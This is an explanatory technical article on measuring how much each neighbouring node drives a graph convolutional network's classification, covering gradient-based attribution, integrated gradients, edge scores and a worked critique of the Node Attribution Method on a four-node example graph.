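# Measuring how much each neighbouring node drives a graph convolutional network's classification of a node

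## What does it mean for a neighbour to drive a classification?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. The nodes might be papers linked by citations, or bank customers linked by transfers. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the model and tested it on citation networks, and many later papers on explaining its predictions use the same data.

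A GCN's output for one node depends on many others, so the cause of a surprising prediction may be the node itself, a direct neighbour or a node further away. Xie and Lu (2019), in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, give the example of a fraudster who manipulates a credit-scoring network to get a high score. If the lender cannot tell which nodes or features produced the score, it will have trouble finding the manipulation among many transactions.

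The target node is the node whose predicted class needs explaining. Its one-hop neighbours are one edge away, and its multi-hop neighbours are several edges away. Attribution methods give each neighbour an attribution score, which measures its share in the target node's prediction. Gradient attribution computes this score from a derivative of the model's output. Removal attribution removes the neighbour and measures how the output changes. Other methods train a mask that weakens edges that are unnecessary for the prediction.

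### Classifying papers by their citations

Cora, a standard citation network, holds 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, which are research topics, and has a list of 1,433 numbers recording the words it uses. Kipf and Welling treated each citation as an undirected edge. They gave their graph convolutional network all the word lists and links but labels for only 20 papers per class, 140 in total, and then measured its accuracy on 1,000 test papers. CiteSeer and PubMed are also citation networks, but differ in size.

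| Network | Papers | Citation links | Classes | Word features | Labelled for training | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

The last column belongs to a plain neural network that classifies each paper from its own words alone. Using the links adds about 26 points on Cora and fewer than 8 on PubMed. Part of that gain probably arises during training, when the links let the network learn from the words of many more papers than the few that have labels. Neighbours therefore matter a good deal overall, but these figures are averages over a thousand papers and don't show which neighbour mattered for a particular paper. To find that out, we have to look at what a single layer computes.

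### What one layer does

A GCN layer takes a table H, with a row for every node and a column for every feature, and returns a new table:

H′ = f(Â H W)

Xie and Lu describe this as two rounds of mixing. The product Â H mixes rows, making each node's new row a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by W, a matrix of trained weights that all nodes share, then mixes columns, so the network can combine features. The function f is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

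Â is the normalised adjacency matrix. Its entry for nodes i and j is the edge weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if an edge joins them and zero otherwise, where d is a node's degree, the number of its edges. The degree includes a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, which Kipf and Welling add to every node. Without self-loops, a layer would sum only the neighbours' features and leave out the node's own. In Kipf and Welling's comparison, self-loops raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.5% on Cora, from 68.7% to 70.3% on CiteSeer and from 77.8% to 79.0% on PubMed. They note a limitation, that the model treats self-loops as equal in importance to edges between nodes, and suggest that the network could learn how heavily to weigh them.

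Training does not change the edge weights, which depend only on the graph. A neighbour with many links gets a smaller weight than one with few. In a citation graph, a widely cited paper therefore passes less to each of its neighbours than a rarely cited one does, whatever the papers contain.

Kipf and Welling's standard model has two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

Here X holds the word features. On Cora, the first layer turns 1,433 features into 16, and the second turns those 16 into seven raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

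The second layer brings in papers that the target neither cites nor is cited by. In the first layer, each paper's row takes in the rows of its direct neighbours. In the second, the target again adds up its neighbours' rows, which now contain the features of the neighbours' own neighbours. Features travel one hop per layer, so with K layers the target's logits depend on the features of every node within K hops, a set called the target's receptive field. In Kipf and Welling's tests on the citation networks, two or three layers worked best and training became difficult beyond about seven, so in practice the candidates for an explanation mostly lie within two or three hops. That can still be many papers if one of the neighbours is a hub.

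### A graph of four nodes

The following toy graph is small enough to work through by hand, and its figures come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. It has four nodes and the edges a-b, a-c and b-d. The target is a, its one-hop neighbours are b and c, and d is two hops away, behind b. Each node has a single feature, with x_a = 1, x_b = 2, x_c = −1.5 and x_d = 3. The model has two layers, both with weight 1 and without ReLU, and it assigns a node to the positive class if its only output logit, z, is above 0.

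With self-loops the degrees are 3 for a and b, and 2 for c and d. The edge a-b therefore has weight 1/√(3·3) = 0.333, and so do the self-loops of a and b. The edges a-c and b-d have weight 1/√(3·2) = 0.408, and the self-loops of c and d have weight 0.5. The first layer gives:

- h_a = 0.333·1 + 0.333·2 + 0.408·(−1.5) = 0.388
- h_b = 0.333·1 + 0.333·2 + 0.408·3 = 2.225
- h_c = 0.408·1 + 0.5·(−1.5) = −0.342

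The second layer adds these up for a with the same edge weights:

z = 0.333·0.388 + 0.333·2.225 + 0.408·(−0.342) = 0.731

The model puts a in the positive class. Because the layers have no nonlinearity between them, row a of Â² also gives the total weight of each node's feature.

| Node | Hops from a | Feature | Total weight in z | Weight × feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
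| b | 1 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| c | 1 | −1.5 | 0.340 | −0.510 |
| d | 2 | 3 | 0.136 | 0.408 |
| Sum | | | | 0.731 |

Each total weight is a sum over two-step routes through the graph. The feature of d has one route, from d to b to a, with weight 0.408·0.333 = 0.136. The feature of a itself has three: staying at a twice (0.111), going to b and back (0.111), and going to c and back (0.167). More than two thirds of the weight on a's own feature comes from the routes through b and c, which suggests that a node's own contribution is hard to separate from its neighbours' contributions.

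Leaving out ReLU makes the arithmetic easier to follow and loses little accuracy on citation data. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that such a linear model performs about as well as a GCN on a variety of tasks. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracies of 81.0% for the linear model and 81.4% for the GCN on Cora, 78.9% and 79.0% on PubMed, and 71.9% and 70.1% on CiteSeer. In a GCN with ReLU, however, the size of a neighbour's contribution depends on which hidden values are positive, and those depend on the other neighbours. Adding ReLU after the first layer here would change h_c from −0.342 to 0, raise z to 0.871, and shrink the contribution of c from −0.510 to −0.204.

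### What "important" can mean

The last column of the table measures, in only one sense, how important each neighbour is. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that an attribution has meaning only relative to a question about the model, and the everyday word "important" does not specify which of several questions is meant.

The last column shows what each node's features add, but a neighbour's presence in the graph also affects z. Attaching a fifth node e with feature 0 to a adds nothing to the sum, but z falls from 0.731 to 0.688 because a's degree rises from 3 to 4 and the weights of all its edges shrink. If the new node is attached to d instead, it is three hops from a and outside the two-layer receptive field, but z still falls to 0.656 because d's degree rises and the edge b-d loses weight. Node b is also the only route from d to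 a, so d's 0.408 could not arrive without it. Whether b should get credit for that depends on whether the question is about b's words or its place in the graph. Removal methods involve the same choice because, as Di Mauro and colleagues stress, "removing" an edge may or may not include recomputing the weights of the remaining edges.

A neighbour's effect also has a direction. Node c has the largest effect in the table, and it works against the prediction. A ranking by absolute size puts c first among the neighbours, while a ranking by support for the positive class puts it last. A user may want either ranking, but a method should at least distinguish neighbours that oppose the prediction from neighbours that are irrelevant to it. Some methods do not, including GNNExplainer, a widely used method that learns a mask over the edges to preserve the prediction. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with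 Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) trace this to the training of the mask, which follows the sign of the gradient and pushes the mask values of opposing edges towards zero. They add that the method can find the opposing edges if the user sets a different class as its target.

The choice of class also matters because the model may be wrong. Suppose a actually belongs to the negative class. A user may want to know what misled the model (mainly b and d) or what evidence there was for the right answer (c). With two classes and one logit, the scores for one class are the scores for the other with the signs reversed. With seven classes, each class has its own logit and its own trained weights, and a neighbour that matters a lot for one class may matter very little for another. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanation methods, separates explaining the phenomenon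 (the true label) from explaining the model (the predicted label). At 81.5% accuracy, the two labels differ for about 185 of the 1,000 Cora test papers.

*Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues, 2023) defines a neighbour's importance as how much it affects the model's classification of a node. Importance therefore depends on the model as well as the graph, and a second GCN with different trained weights may rely on different neighbours. To find out what drives the model, we explain the class it predicts, even when that class is wrong. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues argue that a model that misclassifies a node has still used some neighbours to do so, and they therefore compare every later prediction with the model's original one, right or wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, even if an expert in the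 field would consider different neighbours relevant.

Attribution methods leave the trained weights as they are. Chen and colleagues study a different question, the effect of removing a paper from the training data and fitting the model again.

### Why a score for every neighbour

Many explanation methods return a subgraph, a small part of the graph that is meant to account for the prediction. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factual explanations, subgraphs on which the model still makes its original prediction, from counterfactual ones, minimal changes to the graph that flip the prediction. In the four-node graph, the smallest factual explanation is a alone. Without neighbours, its only edge is the self-loop, now with weight 1, so z = 1 and the class is still positive. This explanation is correct, but it does not show how b, c and d affect the prediction. The larger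 subgraph of a, b and d also keeps the class, with z = 1.597, but it does not separate the effect of b from that of d. It also does not show whether c opposed the prediction or had no effect, since c would be left out in either case.

Llorente and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a subgraph is useful for reducing computation while keeping the information the model relies on most. But it does not rank the neighbours for the classification of one node. A ranking is more flexible too, because a user can cut it off at any length to get a set of neighbours, but cannot recover a ranking from a set alone.

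Scoring each neighbour separately can miss joint effects. Setting the feature of b to 0 leaves z positive, and so does setting the feature of d to 0, but setting both to 0 gives z = 0.731 − 0.444 − 0.408 = −0.121 and flips the class. Here the flip can be calculated from the individual scores, because feature contributions add up in a linear model. With ReLU they may not add up, so a ranking can place two neighbours low even when they together determine the class. A subgraph method that evaluates sets of nodes together may detect this.

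Nobody knows in advance which papers a trained GCN relies on, so any test of a ranking must work without a known right answer. The usual test is the deletion curve, which plots the model's output or accuracy as neighbours are removed in the order of their scores. The random baseline is the same curve with neighbours removed in random order. He and colleagues cite a comparison in which existing methods could struggle to do better than random selection on some datasets.

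## How do gradients score the neighbours of a node?

In the four-node graph, the total weight on a node's feature is also a derivative. If x_d rises by a small amount, z rises by 0.136 times that amount. In a trained GCN, these total weights are not fixed, because ReLU makes the output nonlinear, but the software that trains neural networks can still compute the derivative of the target's logit with respect to a neighbour's features. Gradient attribution turns these derivatives into scores.

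Gradient scoring comes from image classification, where the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel gives a heat map called a saliency map. The graph versions are usually credited to two papers. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried gradient methods on a network that predicts how an infection spreads and on one that predicts how well molecules dissolve in water. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted saliency maps and several other image methods to GCNs that classify molecules and photographed scenes. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) already contained graph versions of saliency maps and three other image methods, although Baldassarre and Azizpour believed that nobody had focused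 on the problem before them.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

Let t be the target node, j a node in its receptive field, f one of j's features and k the class we want to explain. In the two-layer GCN, a small change in the feature x_jf affects the logit z_k in three steps.

1. In the first layer, every node i with an edge to j (including j itself, through its self-loop) adds up its neighbours' features. The input of i's hidden unit m changes by the edge weight Â_ij times the layer weight W₀[f,m].
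2. ReLU passes the change on if the unit is active, meaning that its input is positive, and blocks it otherwise. Let s_im be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.
3. In the second layer, the target adds up its neighbours' hidden units. The change reaches z_k through the edge weight Â_ti and the layer weight W₁[m,k].

Multiplying these factors gives the effect along one path, and adding up the paths through every intermediate node i and hidden unit m gives the gradient:

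∂z_k/∂x_jf = Σ_i Σ_m Â_ti Â_ij · W₀[f,m] W₁[m,k] · s_im

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of sum for any number of layers, in a GCN variant that takes a plain average over neighbours. With K layers, each path runs along K edges and contributes only if every unit on it is active. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) also writes the gradient of an ordinary network as a sum over paths, and the GCN only adds the edge weights.

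Each path combines a route through the graph with a choice of hidden unit. Kipf and Welling's Cora model has 16 hidden units per node, so every two-step route from a neighbour to the target contributes 16 terms to the gradient, some positive and some negative. A node with no route of K steps to the target has a gradient of exactly zero.

A backward pass computes the derivatives without listing each path. It starts with the value 1 at the chosen logit and works towards the input, multiplying by the same weights and adding the results wherever paths meet. One forward and one backward pass give the logit's derivative with respect to every feature of every node, whereas removing neighbours one at a time takes a new forward pass for each.

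In the four-node graph without ReLU, only the edge weights remain, so the gradients are the total weights, which are 0.340 for c, 0.222 for b and 0.136 for d. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) shows that in linear graph networks the layer weights cancel when we compare nodes, so each node's share of the total sensitivity depends only on the graph. The networks in that proof do not scale edges by degree, so a node's share is proportional to the number of its routes to the target, and b and c would tie with two routes each. In the GCN, c has a larger gradient than b because c has fewer edges, which makes the weights on its routes larger.

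With ReLU after the first layer, c's hidden unit is inactive, so the two paths through it contribute nothing to the gradient. One path keeps c's feature at c and then moves it to a (0.204), and the other takes a's feature to c and back (0.167).

| Node | Gradient, no ReLU | Gradient × input, no ReLU | Gradient, with ReLU | Gradient × input, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
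| b | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| c | 0.340 | −0.510 | 0.136 | −0.204 |
| d | 0.136 | 0.408 | 0.136 | 0.408 |
| Sum | | 0.731 | | 0.871 |

For the same graph and features, the plain gradient ranks c first without ReLU and tied with d for last when ReLU is used.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest score is the saliency map. For neighbour j it averages the absolute gradient over all F features:

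saliency(j) = (1/F) Σ_f |∂z_k/∂x_jf|

Llorente and colleagues use this form, which measures how strongly the logit would react to a tiny change in j's features, whatever their current values. Without ReLU, every node's gradient vector is the same vector of trained weights multiplied by that node's total edge weight, so saliency ranks the neighbours in the same order for every class, and the words in their papers have no effect on the ranking. With ReLU, the features affect saliency only by determining which units are active. A GCN's saliency map may therefore reflect a neighbour's position in the graph more than its features.

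Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's actual value and adds up the products:

gradient × input(j) = Σ_f x_jf · ∂z_k/∂x_jf

In the four-node graph without ReLU, each node's score is its total weight times its feature, so the scores add up to z. The ranking by support for the positive class is now b, d, c, instead of c, b, d with plain gradients.

Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution and the gradient multiplied by the input a global one. They illustrate the difference with a formula for someone's future capital, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The second investment has the larger derivative, but a person who put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second gets 1,050 from the first and 500 from the second. The gradient shows where to put the next unit of money, and the gradient multiplied by the input shows where the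 present total comes from. The global attribution therefore seems better suited to explaining a prediction the model has already made.

The two methods also differ on citation data, where each feature stands for a word and is 0 if the paper does not use it. Saliency averages over the whole vocabulary, so most of a neighbour's score can come from words missing from its paper. Gradient times input counts only the words the paper uses, so a missing word cannot contribute, even if the model has learned to treat its absence as evidence.

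Baldassarre and Azizpour found the same contrast in their infection example, where a sick person infects neighbours who aren't immune over certain edges. When they used sensitivity analysis (the squared gradient) to explain why a healthy person became infected, that person's own state got a high score, since being sicker at the start would also make them sicker at the end. A method that splits the output into shares instead gave a negative share to the person's initial health and positive shares to the sick neighbour and the edge between them. They found the second explanation closer to how people describe cause and effect.

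### Integrated gradients

A derivative describes the model only at one point, so it can be zero even for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x no importance, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

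Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of evidence. It moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2·0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

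For a GCN, the gain can be smaller than this suggests. If the network has only ReLU units and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), scaling all features by α scales every hidden unit's input by α. No unit switches on or off between an all-zero baseline and the real input, so the gradient is constant along the line and integrated gradients equal gradient times input. This happens in the four-node graph with ReLU. The two methods can give different scores if the network has biases or smoother activation functions, or if F is a probability instead of a logit.

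The baseline also affects the ranking. With a baseline of 1 for every node in the four-node graph without ReLU, the scores become 0 for a, 0.222 for b, −0.851 for c and 0.272 for d. Now d ranks above b, because b's feature is only 1 above the baseline and d's is 2 above. Zero is the natural baseline for word features, but the value that represents "no evidence" is much less obvious for a bank customer's age or income.

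Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method by axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom where g is flat. Another axiom requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Among methods that integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

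The choice of attribution method matters when two features act jointly. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁. Another method, which averages over all orders of switching the features on, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The same problem would arise when a GCN's classification depends on two neighbours jointly.

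Some evidence suggests that the difference between local and integrated scores appears on graphs. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted known signals in artificial gene networks and trained a GCN to classify whole graphs. When one gene carried the signal, saliency ranked it first every time and integrated gradients ranked it first 70% of the time. When the signal covered a whole pathway, the pathway's genes received 46% of the total absolute score under saliency and 72% under integrated gradients.

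### Variants that alter the backward pass

Several methods from image classification keep the path sum but change how the backward pass treats a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a value through if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvnet lets a value through if the value itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions, so it keeps only paths through active units on which every value arriving at a ReLU is positive.

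In the four-node graph with ReLU, the values arriving at the hidden units of a, b and c are 0.333, 0.333 and 0.408. Because all three are positive, guided backpropagation gives the same result as the ordinary gradient. Deconvnet restores the paths through c that ReLU blocks, so it gives the gradients of the network without ReLU. If we instead explain the negative class, whose logit is −z, all three values become negative and both methods give every node a score of zero.

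Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection graphs give a realistic example of this failure. One person stays healthy because they are immune, and the gradient for the immunity feature is negative. Sensitivity analysis finds the feature, but guided backpropagation drops it and highlights a sick neighbour, which doesn't explain why the person is healthy.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit's value instead of from 1 and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. With ReLU, z is 0.871, with 0.742 from b's hidden unit and 0.129 from a's. LRP then splits the 0.742 into 0.111 for a, 0.222 for b and 0.408 for d, and splits the 0.129 in the same way, which gives c its −0.204. The totals match gradient times input exactly. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two always match for the standard version of LRP in networks whose only nonlinearity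 is ReLU. With other activation functions they can differ. Bias terms take up part of the relevance, as Baldassarre and Azizpour note, so the input features' scores need not add up to the logit.

SmoothGrad keeps the ordinary backward pass but adds random noise to the features, computes the gradient for many noisy copies and averages the results. This should remove fluctuations specific to a single input. Noise doesn't change the gradients of a linear model. With ReLU and noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each feature, c's hidden unit becomes active in about 14% of the copies and a's becomes inactive in about 11%. The average gradient is then 0.210 for b, 0.151 for c and 0.136 for d, so c and d are no longer tied. Llorente and colleagues found almost no difference between saliency, SmoothGrad, deconvnet and guided backpropagation on citation networks, and suspect that two layers are too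 few for the differences to build up.

### Turning many derivatives into one score

Each neighbour in Cora has 1,433 derivatives, one per word, which must be reduced to one number to rank the neighbours. Pope and colleagues set negative derivatives to zero, reasoning that only positive ones mark input that raises the class score, and take the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the rest. Baldassarre and Azizpour use the squared norm of the whole gradient. Llorente and colleagues prefer the mean absolute value, because a norm lets a few features with large derivatives dominate, but they leave open which reduction is best. Xu and colleagues sum the absolute derivatives over all input features and all of the target's outputs, so their influence score is not specific to a class.

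These choices can matter a good deal. The following made-up example has three neighbours with two features each.

| Neighbour | Gradient | Mean absolute value | Squared norm | Norm of positive part | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (0.9, 0) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| v | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| w | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 |

The four reductions rank the neighbours in four different orders. In a GCN without ReLU, the mean absolute value, the squared norm and the norm of the positive part would give the same order, because the neighbours' gradient vectors would be multiples of one another. Two-layer GCNs on citation data may be close to this case.

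The absolute value and the squared norm also drop the gradient's sign, but keeping the sign is not enough to tell supporting neighbours from opposing ones. In the four-node graph, c has a positive gradient because raising x_c would raise z, but its feature is −1.5, so it pulls z down. Pope and colleagues' score would rank c as the neighbour that most supports the positive class. When word features are 0 or 1, this mismatch disappears for the words a paper contains, and the sign of gradient times input can be read directly as support or opposition.

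Signed scores are still easy to misread. The StellarGraph graph-learning library's tutorial *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN* computes signed integrated gradients for a paper in Cora and then prints the "top 10 most important links". The code sorts the links from most positive to most negative and takes the last ten, so it prints the links that count most strongly against the predicted class.

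A further choice is whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. Pope and colleagues use the score before softmax, and StellarGraph uses the probability after it. The two gradients are related by

∂p_k/∂x = p_k · (∂z_k/∂x − Σ_l p_l · ∂z_l/∂x)

where l runs over all classes. The probability gradient compares the effect on class k with the average effect on all classes. Suppose there are two classes, and one neighbour raises both logits by 0.5 while another raises only the predicted class's logit, by 0.3. The logit ranks the first neighbour higher. The probability gives it zero, because it doesn't help the model choose between the classes.

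With a single logit, as in the four-node graph, using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit only multiplies all gradients by p(1 − p), here 0.219, so the ranking stays the same. This factor falls to about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. Scores based on the probability are therefore tiny for confidently classified papers, and an average over many papers mostly reflects the uncertain ones.

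### Gradients for edges

Scores for features leave the links themselves without a score. Baldassarre and Azizpour observed that if edges carry no features, neither gradients nor relevance reach them, although the presence of a connection is information that the network uses. The usual answer is to treat the weight ω_ij of each edge as an input and to differentiate with respect to it:

edge score(i, j) = ∂z_k/∂ω_ij

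He et al. set ω = 1 for every edge and study networks that simply add up neighbours' messages. In a GCN, we have to decide whether ω is the normalised weight, with all other weights held fixed, or the raw weight, which also affects the degrees of the edge's two nodes. The two choices give the following results for the four-node graph without ReLU.

| Edge | Normalised weight changes, others fixed | Raw weight changes, degrees recomputed |
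|---|---|---|
| a-b | 3.225 | 0.524 |
| a-c | −0.434 | −0.209 |
| b-d | 1.000 | −0.015 |

The first figure for a-b is the sum of three parts. In the second layer, the edge weight multiplies b's hidden value, which contributes 2.225. In the first layer, the edge carries b's feature to a, where the self-loop keeps it, adding 0.333·2 = 0.667. The edge also carries a's own feature to b in the first layer, and the second layer returns it to a, adding 0.333. Since b's hidden value includes the message from d, the edge a-b scores high partly because it passes on d's feature. The gradient for b's feature doesn't include d's contribution.

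The two columns give b-d opposite signs. Strengthening this link brings more of d's feature to b, but it also raises b's degree and so weakens the edge a-b, which carries everything from b and d. In this graph the second effect is slightly larger. An edge score from a GCN therefore means little unless you know which weight the software varied.

Edge scores also overlap. Multiplying each normalised weight by its gradient and adding up the results, with self-loops included, gives 1.463, twice the value of z, because every route uses two edges and counts in full towards both scores. Integrated gradients from an empty graph halve the scores, so they add up to z: 0.537 for a-b, 0.204 for b-d, −0.088 for a-c and 0.078 for the self-loops together. He and colleagues instead give each edge a separate weight in every layer. In a linear network, the weights times their gradients then add up to z within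 each layer. In the second layer here, these products are 0.742 for the message from b, −0.140 for the one from c and 0.129 for a's self-loop.

Ranking neighbours with a method that scores edges requires converting the edge scores into node scores. PGExplainer trains a small network to weight the edges. Llorente and colleagues convert its edge scores by giving each one to the node that sends the message, arguing that an edge can be important only if the information it carries is important.

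### Zero gradients without self-loops

In graph networks without self-loops, feature gradients can miss direct neighbours altogether, as Llorente and colleagues argue in an appendix. This happens in a two-layer network when a neighbour j is connected to the target only by their shared edge. The first layer passes j's features to the target, but the second passes them on to the target's neighbours, because the target does not keep its own representation. No two-step route leads from j to the target, so the gradient of the target's output with respect to j's features is zero. But j still takes part in the prediction, because the target's own features can travel to j in the first layer and back in the second.

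The four-node graph shows the effect. Without self-loops the degrees are 2 for a and b and 1 for c and d, so a-b has weight 0.5 and the other two edges have 0.707. Only two features reach the output:

z = 0.75·x_a + 0.354·x_d = 0.75 + 1.061 = 1.811

The gradients for b and c are both zero, so gradient times input also scores them zero, although its scores add up to z exactly. Yet deleting c moves z from 1.811 to 2.0, through two changes. Losing the message that a sends to c and gets back lowers z by 0.5, to 1.311. But a also loses an edge, which raises the weight of a-b from 0.5 to 0.707 and adds 0.689 to z.

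Llorente and colleagues measured how often this matters in trained GCNs without self-loops. When they deleted every neighbour with a non-zero saliency score, 61% of test papers kept their original class on Cora, 75% on CiteSeer and 76% on PubMed. When they deleted all neighbours, the shares fell to 17%, 20% and 43%, so many predictions had depended on neighbours with a score of zero. Part of the gap arises because the network receives no input for a paper that has neither neighbours nor a self-loop. In GCNs with self-loops, both kinds of deletion left the same share of predictions unchanged, 73% on Cora, 76% on CiteSeer and 81% on PubMed.

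When Llorente and colleagues tested GNNExplainer with a mask over nodes, it had the same fault, because it trains the mask with gradients. PGExplainer did score every neighbour that mattered, but it ranked them poorly. The researchers conclude that nobody should use gradient-based methods to judge neighbours in a network without self-loops.

That advice may be too broad, since the zeros are in the feature gradients. In the four-node graph without self-loops, the gradient with respect to the normalised weight of a-c is 1.414, because a's message uses that edge in both directions. Adding self-loops gives c a nonzero feature gradient but does not remove the underlying difficulty, because the 0.167 from a's feature travelling to c and back still counts towards a.

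## What is the Node Attribution Method, and what did its test show?

Xie and Lu published the Node Attribution Method (NAM) in 2019. It was an early attempt to score how much each one-hop and two-hop neighbour of a GCN's target node contributes to the target's logit. Like gradient times input, it combines derivatives with feature values, but it scores the neighbours within each layer separately and then joins the layers. The printed formulas for joining the layers have problems.

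### Why image methods seemed not to fit

Gradient methods for images explain one picture at a time. Xie and Lu argue that this approach does not work for a GCN because its inputs are not independent of one another. Image software treats each row of the feature table as a separate sample, so it relates the target node's output only to that node's own row and gives the neighbours no score.

They add that even the target's own score is incomplete. The image recipe follows the target's features when they stay at the target through both layers, but not when they go to a neighbour in the first layer and return in the second. The target in their illustration has three neighbours, so its features have four routes to the output, and the recipe finds only one.

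Both faults come from how the software handles a batch, not from gradients themselves. An ordinary backward pass from the target's logit already reaches every neighbour by every route. NAM was therefore less necessary than its authors believed, though splitting the calculation by layer and by route makes it easier to follow.

Xie and Lu also decided against perturbation methods, which cover part of the input and measure how the output changes. Their objection was that it is hard to know in advance how large a part to cover, and that a paper's word list has no local patterns like those in a picture. This applies to blocks of features but not to whole nodes, which their own test deletes.

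### The three rules

The Node Attribution Method (NAM) treats the two rounds of mixing in a GCN layer separately. The first produces the target node's summed row, and the second produces its new row. Xie and Lu give one rule for use within a layer, one for each node, and one for connecting the layers.

1. Within a layer, take the ordinary derivative of the new row with respect to the summed row. This is the layer's weight matrix times the slope of the activation function: g = W · σ′. In the last layer they use the logit, not the probability.
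2. For each node that feeds into the sum, multiply its row by that derivative and add up over the features: C = hᵀ · g. The result is the node's score in that layer.
3. Across layers, multiply the layer scores along each route from a node to the target, and add up the routes.

Which routes count depends on where the node sits.

| Starting node | Routes in a two-layer GCN | In the four-node graph |
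|---|---|---|
| Target | Stay at the target twice, or go to a neighbour and back | a→a→a, a→b→a, a→c→a |
| One-hop neighbour | Wait one layer and then move, move and then stay at the target, or go through a node joined to both | b→b→a and b→a→a, c→c→a and c→a→a |
| Two-hop neighbour | Go through each node joined to both | d→b→a |

A one-hop neighbour has a route of the last type only if it and the target share another neighbour, as when three papers all cite one another. The four-node graph has no such triangle. The list is complete, so any error must come from the value NAM assigns to each route.

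### Checking the formulas

The English version of the paper omits the edge weight from the second rule, so a widely cited paper gets as much credit as a rarely cited one with the same row. On the four-node graph without ReLU, the printed rules give d a score of 6.67, b 5.22 and c −0.07, although the logit z is only 0.731. All scores for this graph are hand calculations, not results from the paper. The omission is probably a mistake, since the Chinese version multiplies by the edge weight in the corresponding formula.

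Even with the edge weights restored, the third rule can count a message twice. On the route from d through b to a, d sends b 0.408·3 = 1.225 in the first layer, which is d's score there. In the second layer, b sends a 0.333·2.225 = 0.742, which is b's score. The rule multiplies the two scores and gets 0.908. But b's hidden value of 2.225 already includes the 1.225 from d, so the rule counts d's message once by itself and again as part of b.

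The same thing happens on every route. The product of layer scores equals the route's actual contribution to z multiplied by the hidden value of the middle node:

| Route | Actual contribution to z | Hidden value of middle node | Product of layer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| d→b→a | 0.408 | 2.225 | 0.908 |
| b→b→a | 0.222 | 2.225 | 0.494 |
| b→a→a | 0.222 | 0.388 | 0.086 |
| c→c→a | −0.306 | −0.342 | 0.105 |
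| c→a→a | −0.204 | 0.388 | −0.079 |

Adding up the routes before rounding gives 0.908 for d, 0.581 for b and +0.026 for c. Although b contributes slightly more, d now ranks above b because d's only route runs through the node with the largest hidden value.

The result for c is much worse. Node c lowers z by 0.510, the largest effect of any neighbour, but a user would conclude from the method that c hardly matters and, if anything, supports the positive class. This happens because, on the route that stays at c, a negative contribution is multiplied by a negative hidden value, and the positive product nearly cancels the other route.

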